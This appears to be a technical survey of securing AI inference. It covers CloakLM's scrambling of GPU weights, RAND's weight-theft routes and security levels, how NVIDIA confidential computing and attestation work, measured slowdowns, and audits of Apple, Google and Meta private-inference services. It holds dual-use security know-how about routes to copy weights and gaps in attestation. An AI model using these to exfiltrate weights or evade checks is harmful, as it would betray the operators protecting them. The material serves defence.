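Jain and colleagues describe two earlier attacks that worked from outside the serving software. In Hermes, a device on the PCIe bus recorded the traffic between host and GPU, and the attackers rebuilt a neural network from that traffic without losing any information. In TunnelS, a machine that took no part in the inference used a modified driver to copy GPU memory while the bus was idle, without interrupting the model.

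Raw memory is useful to a thief because serving software stores weights in an orderly way, with neighbouring parts of a layer next to each other. CloakLM, the defence that Jain and colleagues propose, removes that order:

1. When the service starts, CloakLM loads the model's layers in a random order.
2. It scatters each layer's weights over separate 2 MB pages of physical memory. The GPU's page tables record the true positions, so the model runs as before.
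3. It can move the pages again from time to time, so that pieces copied at different moments do not fit together.
4. It fills spare capacity on the PCIe bus with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

The researchers tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S cards against an attacker who knew the model's architecture and had one correct input and output for checking guesses. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model from an ordinary memory copy in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time. In a simulated Hermes attack on a small two-class classifier, random loading order alone cut the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

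The overhead was small. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in answering requests. Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. Each rearrangement of the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and overall performance stayed stable with one rearrangement every 1,500 inference steps.

The extra bus traffic is the weaker part of the defence. It slowed a 48 GB copy from 45 seconds to over 8 minutes, but at that rate an attacker could still copy 140 GB in about 25 minutes. The delay helps only if someone notices the copying and stops it.

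Scattering the pages protects the weights better, but anyone who can read the page tables, such as an attacker who controls the host, can put the weights back in order. A fine-tuned version of an open model may be easier to reassemble than CloakLM's tests suggest, because an attacker could match each 2 MB piece to the most similar part of the public original. CloakLM rearranges only the weights, so it does not hide prompts or KV caches.

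### RAND's security levels

The 2024 RAND report lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five security levels. Each level should protect against a more capable attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a state operation with 1,000 people, years of time and up to $1 billion. RAND asked experts how feasible each route was for each kind of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). These are some of RAND's scores:

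| Route to the weights | Amateur | Professional, opportunistic | Crime syndicate or insider | State, standard operation | State, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Existing flaws in AI software and hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
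| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Breaking physical protection of hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

RAND's table lists attacks on flaws in the software and chips, such as the LeftoverLocals memory leak, near the top and attacks that measure an accelerator or break into its hardware near the bottom. Going by this ranking, a company should fix its drivers and train its staff before it defends against attackers who measure its accelerators with antennas.

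The scores are a limited guide to accelerators today. They describe attacks on an average technology company with only basic security, and a route counts as successful if it helps the attacker towards the weights, even if other steps remain. Experts disagreed especially about side channels. RAND also collected the scores before anyone had demonstrated Rowhammer on a graphics card. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later paper by Nevo, the lead researcher on the RAND report, still includes side channels among the routes.

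Most of the protections for accelerators appear at the two highest levels. Level 4 requires confidential computing, protection against the simplest attacks that exploit emissions, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Level 5 adds stronger measures against side channels, such as deliberate noise and delays, and requires keeping weights on a completely isolated network except in production use. In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve at the time.

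The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists, is trying to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), requires shielded racks, accelerators that detect tampering, and a physical limit on outgoing data. The limit is meant to make stealing the weights take too long, even if nobody notices the attempt.

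If an operator capped outgoing data at about 32 kB per second, a terabyte would take a year to leave. At roughly 4 bytes per token, that cap allows 8,000 tokens of text per second, which could be enough for an internal research team but is far too little for a large public service. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others expected them to be ineffective and to disrupt legitimate use.

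Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's reasoning text before its answers leave the protected area. They acknowledge that the limit works only while the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. The limit therefore protects large models, but a prompt or a key would still get through in a fraction of a second.

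## How does confidential computing protect inference on a GPU?

Confidential computing is meant to let an operator run a model without being able to read the prompts, the answers or the weights. It decrypts the data so that the chip can work at full speed, and relies on the hardware to prevent anyone else from reading it. Cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted data could in principle provide the same protection, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, which is impractical for large interactive models.

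CPUs had this protection first. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of a confidential virtual machine with a key that the operator doesn't have, but they don't cover an attached GPU. NVIDIA extended the protection to the GPU with the H100. It gave early users access in July 2023 and later made the feature generally available for virtual machines with one GPU. The GPU still needs a confidential virtual machine, because prompts and weights pass through the CPU on their way to the GPU.

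NVIDIA has published an outline of the design but few details, so researchers at IBM and Ohio State University worked out much of the rest by experiment. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gave a first account, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues), presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, gave a fuller one.

### How the GPU starts

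The operator turns on confidential mode and resets the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, an H100 then becomes usable as follows:

1. The chip already contains a unique secret key, which NVIDIA burned into it during manufacture, and a certificate for that key.
2. A security processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and each piece then checks the next. The GPU also records a hash, or measurement, of what it loads. This is called measured boot.
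3. The GPU combines its secret key with the firmware measurements to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign reports.
4. NVIDIA's driver, inside the confidential virtual machine, opens an authenticated session with the GPU. The two agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it, with separate ones for different directions and kinds of traffic.
5. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from a protected region of GPU memory, which can take up about 90% of the total.
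6. Software in the virtual machine requests an attestation report, which has 64 records of measurements. The software checks that the signature leads back to NVIDIA's root certificate and that NVIDIA has not revoked any certificate on the way. It then compares the measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version.
7. If everything matches, the software marks the GPU as ready, and programs can run on it.

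A valid signature shows only that firmware is genuine. NVIDIA also signed older versions that may have known flaws, and an operator can change the GPU's settings. The attestation report lets the customer detect both problems before sending any data.

Before the GPU passes to another customer, a reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory.

### What is encrypted and what is only blocked

| Where the data is | Protection from the host operator |
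|---|---|
| Memory of the confidential virtual machine | Encryption by the CPU |
| Shared area of host memory, and the PCIe bus | Encryption by the driver or the GPU |
| GPU compute units and caches | Blocked access, no encryption |
| GPU's on-board memory (HBM) | Blocked access, no encryption |
| NVLink between Hopper GPUs | No encryption |
| NVLink between Blackwell GPUs | Encryption by the GPUs |

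The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a shared area called a staging buffer or bounce buffer. To send a prompt to the GPU, the driver encrypts it and puts it in the buffer. The GPU copies it, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Answers return the same way. The operator can read the buffer but sees only encrypted data. The encryption depends on a counter that advances with each message, so the GPU rejects an old message if someone resends it.

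Gu and colleagues, and Yin and Wang (2026) in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that the GPU protects its on-board memory by access control alone. NVIDIA's own description of the H100 agrees. Weights, activations and KV caches are therefore unencrypted in HBM, and their confidentiality depends on the firewall. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) instead says that data stays encrypted in GPU memory.

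The justification is that HBM is in the same package as the processor. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its threat model. This argument is weaker for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a cheaper card that NVIDIA also supports in confidential mode. Its GDDR7 memory chips are on the circuit board, outside the processor's package.

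Confidential mode also limits some measuring tools. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's kernel profiler stops recording and that the GPU's usual timing functions give unreliable results. NVIDIA restricts both to prevent side channels. Confidential mode also turns off performance counters, which the 2018 attacks on shared GPUs relied on.

### Checking a closed system from outside

Gu and colleagues could not read the GPU's firmware or the source code of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on it. But part of the driver is open source, so they added code to record what the driver sent to the GPU and received back. They replaced the libraries that the closed parts call with modified versions to see which encryption keys were used. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

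They also tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire 16 MB block of control registers from the host, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 reads) with it on. NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 registers contain, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving them readable is harmless.

The researchers identified six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. Bulk data and most commands were encrypted, but some of the information around them was not:

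- The contents of management commands were encrypted, but most of the bookkeeping data that accompanies them was readable. The host could follow the progress of commands, and might be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder some of them.
- Larger transfers of management data took measurably longer, so their timing could reveal their size.
- Commands to wipe memory were signed, which prevents tampering, but readable. The signals that report completion had no protection, so the host could alter them.

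These leaks could help an operator infer what kind of work the GPU is doing, but the researchers did not recover any prompts or weights through them. They reported the problems to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping data and hiding the timing differences.

The path CUDA uses to transfer prompts and weights was the hardest to examine. Gu and colleagues saw that CUDA obtained the right keys and used them, but they describe their explanation of how CUDA protects each type of data as speculation. They also tested only one H100 at a time, with an AMD CPU.

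### One private request

Suppose a company wants to run a private model on a rented GPU without showing the weights or its users' prompts to the cloud company. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes a working version of the attestation steps, which the security company built on Google Cloud with Intel CPUs and an H100. It also describes a key service that releases the key to an encrypted disk. If the disk holds the weights, a request could go like this:

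1. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine with a GPU in confidential mode. The weights are on its disk in encrypted form.
2. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The key service, which the model company controls, sends it a fresh random number.
3. The virtual machine obtains a signed report from the CPU. The report contains the random number, a hash of the public key, and measurements of the software that the machine started with. The virtual machine also obtains the GPU's report.
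4. The key service checks both reports. It confirms that the signatures lead back to the chip makers, that the software is the version it expects, and that debugging is off. It then encrypts the key to the weights with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its private memory. The driver encrypts them again for the journey to the GPU, which decrypts them into its protected region.
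6. The user's device sends a random number of its own and makes the same checks. It then encrypts the prompt so that only this virtual machine can decrypt it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt, turns it into tokens and passes them to the GPU through the staging buffer. The GPU runs prefill and decode, and keeps the KV cache in its protected region.
8. The new tokens return through the staging buffer. The virtual machine turns them into text and encrypts the answer for the user's device.

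The random number prevents the operator from replaying an earlier report, made when the machine was running different software. The hash of the public key prevents the operator from forwarding a genuine report from a protected machine while substituting a key of its own. Without this check, the user's device would encrypt the prompt with the operator's key, and the operator could read it.

Protection also depends on where the encrypted connection ends. Web services often decrypt traffic at a front-end server, and if the cloud company did so here, it could read the prompt before the confidential virtual machine received it.

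A key service lets the model company stop releasing the key, for example after someone finds a flaw in the software. CENSUS notes that a virtual machine can instead keep its own key, sealed so that only the same machine in the same state can recover it. This avoids depending on an outside service, but nobody can revoke the key remotely.

None of these steps stops another customer from probing a shared prompt cache.

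### Whom the user still has to trust

CENSUS found that the basic attestation checks worked but depended on trusting several companies. The main concern was that Intel's certification service can derive the private key used to authenticate each CPU's reports, so Intel could sign a false report that would pass every check. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but a customer would have no cryptographic way to detect it.

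CENSUS also tried to confirm that the measurements matched public source code. It succeeded for the Intel program that signs the CPU's reports, by rebuilding the program and getting the same hash. At the time, it could not do the same for the TDX module, the Intel software that separates the virtual machine from the host. Google provided a way to verify the virtual machine's firmware, but not the firmware's source code. A customer could therefore confirm that the TDX module and the firmware were the expected versions, but could not find out everything they did.

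Checking only the GPU's report would leave another gap, because the report covers the GPU's firmware but not the driver in the virtual machine, and a malicious driver could tamper with the session keys. The customer has to verify the driver on the CPU side, for example by measuring the whole disk image. Intel offers a service that can check a CPU and a GPU together, but it did not work on Google Cloud during the tests, so CENSUS linked the two checks itself.

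| Party | What the user relies on it for |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | The GPU, its secret key, the firmware, the driver, and correct reference values |
| Intel or AMD | The CPU, its firmware, and the keys behind its reports |
| Cloud company | The virtual machine's firmware, physical security, and keeping the service running |
| Model company | Software in the virtual machine that doesn't record or forward prompts |
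| Operator of the key service | Releasing the key only to machines that pass the checks |
| Operator of an outside attestation service, if there is one | Honest and correct verdicts |
| Maker of the user's app | Making the checks, and encrypting the prompt to the right machine |

Attestation can show which program the model company is running, but that program could still write every prompt to a log. To rule this out, someone has to inspect the code and check that it matches the measurement in the attestation report.

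Using an outside attestation service saves the customer work but means trusting another company. CENSUS found a bug in Intel's service during the tests and reported it. CENSUS recommends that customers compare the service's verdict with the original report.

### Why small transfers suffer most

Confidential mode barely slows computation, because the GPU works on unencrypted data in its own memory. Yin and Wang ran a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications, launched as one unit, on a B300, a Blackwell data-centre chip. The chain took 7.04 seconds with confidential mode on and 7.03 seconds with it off.

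The cost arises when the CPU and GPU communicate, and much of it is the same however little they exchange. Asad and Grunseid measured the time to submit one kernel on a B200, another Blackwell chip. It rose from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, because each submission now uses an encrypted command channel. In their test of vLLM with a model of 9 billion parameters, each decode step needed about 185 submissions:

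185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

With eight requests in a batch, the measured time per step rose by the same amount, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, so the server produced a third fewer tokens per second. A larger batch takes longer to compute but needs no more submissions, so the added 2.3 milliseconds would be a smaller share of each step.

Confidential mode also prevents the CPU and GPU from overlapping their work. Normally the GPU can start the next step while the previous token is still on its way back to the CPU. In confidential mode the program has to wait for the transfer to finish, and transfers from one program mostly happen one at a time. Yin and Wang found that vLLM's usual method of overlapping steps, which saves about 3 milliseconds per step on an unprotected B300, added about 4 milliseconds in confidential mode.

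The two studies disagree about which small operations cause most of the delay. In their vLLM test, Yin and Wang ruled out kernel launches as the main cause and traced nearly all of the delay to six small copies per step, each of which took about 44 times as long as usual. The studies used different machines and software versions, so each may be right for its own set-up. Both suggest that software should communicate less often and in larger pieces.

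### Measured slowdowns

The table's B200 results come from Asad and Grunseid, and its B300 results come from Yin and Wang. The H100 result comes from *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments required repeatedly swapping models in and out of GPU memory.

| Work | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One model, software adapted to confidential mode | One B200 | Under 1% on most tests |
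| One small model, unmodified SGLang | One B200 | 34 to 39% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, 2,048-token answers | Four B200s | 1.5% |
| The same | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| The same model, 256-token answers | Eight B200s | 14% |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10 to 13% with 16-bit numbers |
| Large model with few requests | One B300 | 1% |
| Ordinary (dense) models, default vLLM | One B300 | 13 to 14% |
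| Mixture-of-experts models, default vLLM | One B300 | 25 to 28% |
| Fetching a stored KV cache from host memory | One B300 | First token takes 131% longer |
| Swapping models | One H100 | 31 to 41% |

Both Blackwell studies come from companies in the confidential computing business, and most of the B300 figures come from single runs, which can mislead. Asad and Grunseid measured slowdowns of 1.1% and 4.8% for the same eight-GPU setting in different series, and settled on about 3% after repeating the test. The large differences between workloads are more reliable than any one percentage.

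Software causes most of the slowdown from confidential computing on a single GPU. Asad and Grunseid nearly eliminated the slowdown with a few changes, including returning each token on a separate CPU thread so that the main program didn't have to wait. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed for a dense model by changing one setting so that vLLM no longer tried to overlap steps. The standard software doesn't apply either fix by default.

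Confidential computing tends to slow inference by a larger percentage on faster chips, because the calculations take less time while the delays it adds stay about the same. With the same software and model, Yin and Wang measured a speed loss of about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on a B300. An earlier benchmark, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), found a larger loss on the H200 than on the H100. The largest model it tested, with 70 billion parameters, lost almost no speed on the H100.

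Moving large amounts of data is also slow. On the B300, one program could send data to the GPU at only about a fifth of the speed it reached without protection. Loading a 59 GiB model took 287 seconds with vLLM's default method. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by sending the weights over several separately encrypted connections at once.

This is a problem for services that keep KV caches in host memory, because the data must be encrypted each time it returns to the GPU. An operator can reduce the traffic by storing only the parts of the cache that requests have used more than once. On the RTX PRO 6000, this cut the wait for the first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

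Splitting prefill and decode between machines, as large services tend to do, is harder still. The network card normally reads GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so each KV cache must go from the first GPU through both CPUs to the second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this effect. Their low figures are for a model on a single server, and a large service might lose considerably more performance.

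### Groups of GPUs

The largest models need several GPUs, which exchange activations over NVLink. On Hopper, the first version of confidential mode covered only one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe for servers with eight H100s or H200s. This mode gives all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one confidential virtual machine, and attestation covers all of them. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in this mode for speed. No other tenant shares the links, but someone who could tap them inside the server would see unencrypted data.

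Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic. Asad and Grunseid found that on the B200 this encryption reduced the speed of large transfers between GPUs by 10 to 18% and made very small ones take about four times as long. Their results contradict a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, which said that the encryption would not reduce performance. Short answers slowed more in the eight-GPU tests because prefill sends a lot of data between GPUs, and a short answer has few decode steps over which to spread the delay. Dividing the model among four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown and kept 94% of the speed.

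With encrypted links, several customers can share one server in confidential mode. Yin and Wang divided an eight-GPU B300 server into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Two customers with two GPUs each ran programs at the same time, and each could see only its own pair. Data moved between the GPUs in a pair at 510 GB per second. Yin and Wang did not run programs on groups of four or eight, but Asad and Grunseid ran models on B200 groups of both sizes.

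The host operator still controls how the groups connect. A host program called Fabric Manager sets up the NVLink switches. Yin and Wang found that attestation covered neither this program nor the routes it set, so a customer can check the GPUs in the group but has to trust the operator about where the links lead. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in its own protected virtual machine and signing its settings.

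Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell both still used staging buffers as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, although Blackwell was also expected to eliminate them. Under a newer standard for trusted devices, a GPU that has passed attestation could read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, and hardware would encrypt the PCIe link. This should remove much of the overhead of small transfers. Linux gained its first support for this method in February 2026.

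For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA has announced confidential computing across a whole rack of CPUs and GPUs.

### Confidential mode and MIG

NVIDIA has made conflicting statements about whether customers can use confidential mode on a MIG partition. NVIDIA says on its MIG product page that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs isolate each partition with confidential computing. But when a user of its developer forum could not get the two to work together, a reply in the thread *MIG + Confidential Computing* said that the combination was "not currently supported".

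Other evidence favours the forum reply. CENSUS could not turn on MIG in its confidential virtual machine, though it did not establish whether the cause was Google's set-up or NVIDIA's software. NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 580 list only modes that assign whole GPUs. In another forum thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user pointed out that NVIDIA's first white paper had described several confidential tenants on one GPU but the newer one did not. Nobody in the thread had made such sharing work.

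A customer should therefore expect to pay for a whole GPU, which is expensive for a small model. But no other tenant runs programs on the same chip, which rules out timing attacks between MIG partitions and Rowhammer attacks from a neighbour's program.

### Other makers' accelerators

Forough and colleagues compare six confidential computing platforms, of which only NVIDIA's covers an accelerator. The other five, from Intel, AMD and Arm, protect programs or virtual machines on a CPU. AMD's platform, SEV-SNP, does not by itself protect data on an AMD GPU. The comparison does not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Researchers have designed protection for other accelerators, including Graphcore's IPU in 2023.

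A cloud company can truthfully say that a model runs in a confidential virtual machine even if the attached accelerator has no protection. To confirm that the accelerator is protected too, a customer needs an attestation report from it as well as one from the CPU.

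## Which AI services use confidential computing, and what can users check?

Apple, Google and Meta each run some consumer AI features on servers designed so that the company's own staff cannot read the prompts. The three companies make similar promises, but outsiders can check much more of Apple's and Meta's systems than of Google's. Microsoft and Anthropic have also published designs, but these have not reached the same kind of everyday use.

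### What is in use

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. At first PCC ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google Cloud for harder tasks such as complex reasoning and tool use (*Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). NVIDIA said at the time that its GPUs were already in use there. Apple said the Google Cloud version would reach its full set of protections gradually over the summer. iOS 27, which brings the new Siri to the public, was due on 14 September (Engadget, *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026).

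Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, Pixel phones use it for Magic Cue, which makes timely suggestions, and for summaries in the Recorder app. Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests wording. In May 2026 Meta added Incognito Chat, a general chatbot described in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*.

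| Service | Main chips | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC in Apple's data centres | Apple's own | Compiled software and some source code |
| Apple PCC on Google Cloud | NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, Intel CPUs, Google's Titan security chip | Compiled software, promised in June 2026 |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google's TPUs, with AMD CPUs at the front end | An auditor's report |
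| Meta Private Processing | NVIDIA H100 GPUs, AMD CPUs | Compiled software, for eligible researchers |

Microsoft announced a preview of confidential inferencing on Azure in September 2024, starting with Whisper, a speech-to-text model. It also rents out confidential virtual machines with H100s, where customers can run their own models. Anthropic published research on confidential inference in June 2025 with the security company Pattern Labs. Neither the preview nor the research is evidence that Azure's chat models or Claude normally run this way.

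### Prompts, weights and exceptions

The three consumer services protect prompts and answers, but are mostly not designed to protect model weights. Google and Meta run their own models on their own servers, so they have no reason to hide the weights from the operator. Apple runs models on Google Cloud, where confidential computing should also keep the weights from Google's administrators, but Apple's promises are about user data, and Google helped to build the models. A company that rents a confidential virtual machine for a private model needs to protect both the weights and the prompts and answers, and Anthropic's research covers both.

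Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) also covers the KV cache. Meta turns off any cache that would outlast a request, and the user's phone sends the conversation history again with each request. This prevents other users from probing a shared prompt cache, but the server has to repeat prefill for the whole conversation.

Some data still leaves the protected system. If a WhatsApp user asks about recent news, the model may write a web search query and send it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity and limits each prompt to five queries of up to 100 characters each, but that is still enough text to reveal a rare illness and the name of a town. Users can see the queries or turn web search off.

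Apple has similar exceptions. It says in its privacy notice of September 2026 that some requests use web search, and that users can turn on extensions that send requests to other services. For requests to PCC itself, Apple may record the approximate size of the request and response, the feature used and the time taken, but not the content. Apple does not say in the notice which requests go to Google Cloud.

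Some image and shape tools show a pop-up before they send data to Google Cloud, and press reports disagree about whether this pop-up is related to PCC. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (2026) connects the two, while Cult of Mac's *Apple just added a Google Cloud warning for your iPhone’s AI features* says that the tools are separate from PCC. Users therefore can't rely on the pop-up alone to tell whether PCC's protections apply.

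Users of PCC also have little control over what leaves the device. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that the operating system chose between the local model and PCC without telling the user, and had no setting to use only local models. On the version of macOS they tested, proofreading stayed on the device but summarising did not. Users can turn on a report in the privacy settings to see afterwards which requests PCC processed. WhatsApp offers a similar report, also off by default.

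### Why someone has to inspect the software

Attestation gives the user's phone a signed hash of the server's software, but the hash doesn't show whether the program deletes prompts or copies them to a file. The phone can only check whether the hash is on a list of approved versions, and someone still has to find out what those versions do.

WhatsApp makes the connection between hash and software as follows:

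1. Before Meta releases a new version, it archives the software for researchers and sends the hash to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare records the hash in a log and signs it.
2. When a phone connects, it sends a fresh random number. The server replies with an attestation report that includes this number, Cloudflare's signatures, and a list of versions that Meta has withdrawn.
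3. The phone checks that the log includes all the required components and that none has expired or been withdrawn. If any check fails, the phone sends no messages.
4. Researchers obtain the logged software and look for anything that would store or forward messages.

The log makes it hard for Meta to secretly run a special version for one user, because the phone would reject software that wasn't in the log. Meta could still log a malicious version, but doing so would leave evidence. Meta (2025) requires that an attempt to weaken the protection either make the system refuse to work or become publicly discoverable. Discovery depends on researchers examining the software, and some users may have sent messages to it by then.

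Users also have to trust the company that keeps the log. Many transparency logs use a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that lets outsiders detect if someone has removed or changed an old entry. Meta states in a footnote that its log is a simple one, maintained by a third party without a Merkle tree. If that third party, Cloudflare, altered the log, outsiders would have a harder time proving it.

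Meta keeps its models and system prompts private but logs their hashes so that it can't change them unnoticed. It says that no code or executable software is private. A private system prompt could still affect privacy by instructing the model to put more personal detail into web searches. Researchers could not find this by reading the code, though users could spot it in the queries.

For PCC, Apple publishes the compiled server software, part of the source code, and an environment where researchers can run the server software. But the builds are not reproducible, so outsiders cannot compile the source and get the same hash. To be sure what a program does, they have to study the compiled version, which is much slower than reading source code.

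Dittmar and colleagues studied the software on Apple's devices and tested how the servers responded. The devices used the published protocol, and the answers showed no sign of depending on earlier requests. However, the servers did not perform all the checks that Apple had described. PCC uses a long-lived token for each device, and one-time tokens derived from it, to confirm that a request comes from an eligible device without identifying its owner.

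- Apple's documentation said that the server checked whether each one-time token came from the long-lived token sent with it. In the tests, it accepted tokens from two different devices together.
- One-time tokens worked for between two and five requests.
- The published source code included a check on the long-lived token's signature, but the check appeared to be switched off.

None of these faults exposed a prompt, but they show why reading the source code is not enough. Anyone who had done only that would have concluded that the signature check was working.

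The Google Cloud version of PCC is meant to open more of the system to inspection. Confidential computing normally treats the host's software as hostile and leaves it out of the attestation. Apple does not want to rely on confidential computing alone to prevent attacks from the host, such as side channels, so it applies its transparency rules to the host's software too. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built an open-source host system for this purpose. Apple has also promised to publish all the compiled software and give researchers access to live servers.

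Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every Google Cloud machine in PCC, because a valid attestation report shows that a chip is genuine but not that it is in a guarded data centre. Meta also logs which CPUs may take part. Apple requires attestation based on at least two independent manufacturers for components that could leak user data. This reduces the danger that CENSUS identified with Intel, where one company could sign a false report that passed every check.

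Google gives outsiders the least to check. In its November 2025 technical brief, Google says that an external auditor has validated the design and that Google plans to add ways for others to verify the system more deeply. Until it adds them, users have to rely on Google and its auditor.

### Hiding which user reaches which machine

An operator or intruder who compromised a single server could still spy on a chosen person by routing that person's requests to it. Apple, Google and Meta try to prevent this by separating the user's identity from the request before they choose a server.

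The phone encrypts the request and sends it through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the user's internet address but can't read the request, while the AI company receives the request without the address. The phone uses an anonymous token to show that it may use the service. Apple's tokens use blind signatures, in which the company signs a token without seeing its contents. The company can later recognise its signature but can't tell who it signed the token for.

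If requests go to machines at random, an attacker has to compromise a large part of the system to be confident of catching one person's data. Suppose that an attacker controls one server out of 1,000. The chance that at least one of a user's 100 requests reaches it is:

1 − (999 ÷ 1,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Random routing therefore protects a particular person fairly well, but at any given time a busy service would still be sending some users' requests to the compromised server.

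The protection fails if the relay company and the AI company combine their records. Some WhatsApp features use the relay only to choose a machine, then send messages to it directly, which can reveal the user's IP address to Meta. For these features, Meta relies on random selection of the machines further along, strict limits on retries and a minimum number of machines to choose from. A relay also can't hide who the user is if the prompt contains their name.

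### What the auditors found

Google hired the security company NCC Group, which worked from April to September 2025. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), it reviewed the whole architecture and then examined selected components in detail. In the relay that hides users' addresses, the auditors found a timing side channel that could identify users under certain conditions. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google considered the risk low because traffic from the system's many simultaneous users obscures the signal. That is plausible for a busy relay, but the risk depends on the amount of traffic, as it does with timing attacks on prompt caches.

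NCC Group (2025) also reported that its coverage of several components was limited, including the relay, the log and the attestation between the front end and the servers that run the model. Because users can't yet inspect the system themselves, these are some of the parts they most need to trust.

Meta commissioned two reviews of Private Processing, which together listed 49 issues, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. NCC Group found 21 of them in 115 person-days, mainly by reading source code. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists the other 28 and rates eight as high severity, four as medium, four as low and 12 as informational.

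One high-severity issue was that attestation did not guarantee that a report was fresh. An attacker who stole the private key from one compromised machine could have presented that machine's old attestation report from an unprotected server, and phones would have accepted it. Meta's current design prevents this with a fresh random number.

Two of the medium-severity issues concerned changes of encryption keys. If Meta could give one user a different key from everyone else's, it could recognise that user's supposedly anonymous requests. Meta now says that the content-delivery company Fastly distributes the keys, so Meta can't choose which user receives which key.

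Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a confidential virtual machine may receive settings or other files from the host after the hardware has measured its software. If those files can change how the program behaves, an operator can use them to defeat the protection without changing the attestation report. Developers therefore have to measure every important input and check any others before using them.

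Trail of Bits says that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. The auditors found them in the design and code before launch, when the hardware could already produce valid attestation reports. Without the audit, users' phones might have approved a system that did not provide the promised privacy.

An audit also goes out of date. Meta releases a new base image for its virtual machines every week and sets the old ones to expire within weeks, so the software the auditors reviewed in 2025 is no longer in use. Frequent releases fix flaws sooner, but researchers have to keep checking the new versions.

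### Monitoring for misuse

A provider that can't read prompts can't search them for signs of fraud or other harmful use. On an ordinary service, the provider can run classifiers over conversations, compare activity across accounts, and have staff review suspicious cases, but private inference removes most of these options.

Meta runs the classifiers inside the protected system. The log includes their settings and a database for "integrity checks". Meta also hides the amount of traffic between the main service and the classifiers, because the length of a message could reveal the result. The system can therefore respond to a harmful request during the conversation, while Meta's staff are not supposed to learn that the request was made. But Meta keeps its models private, so outside researchers may have no good way to find out what the classifiers flag or how often they are wrong.

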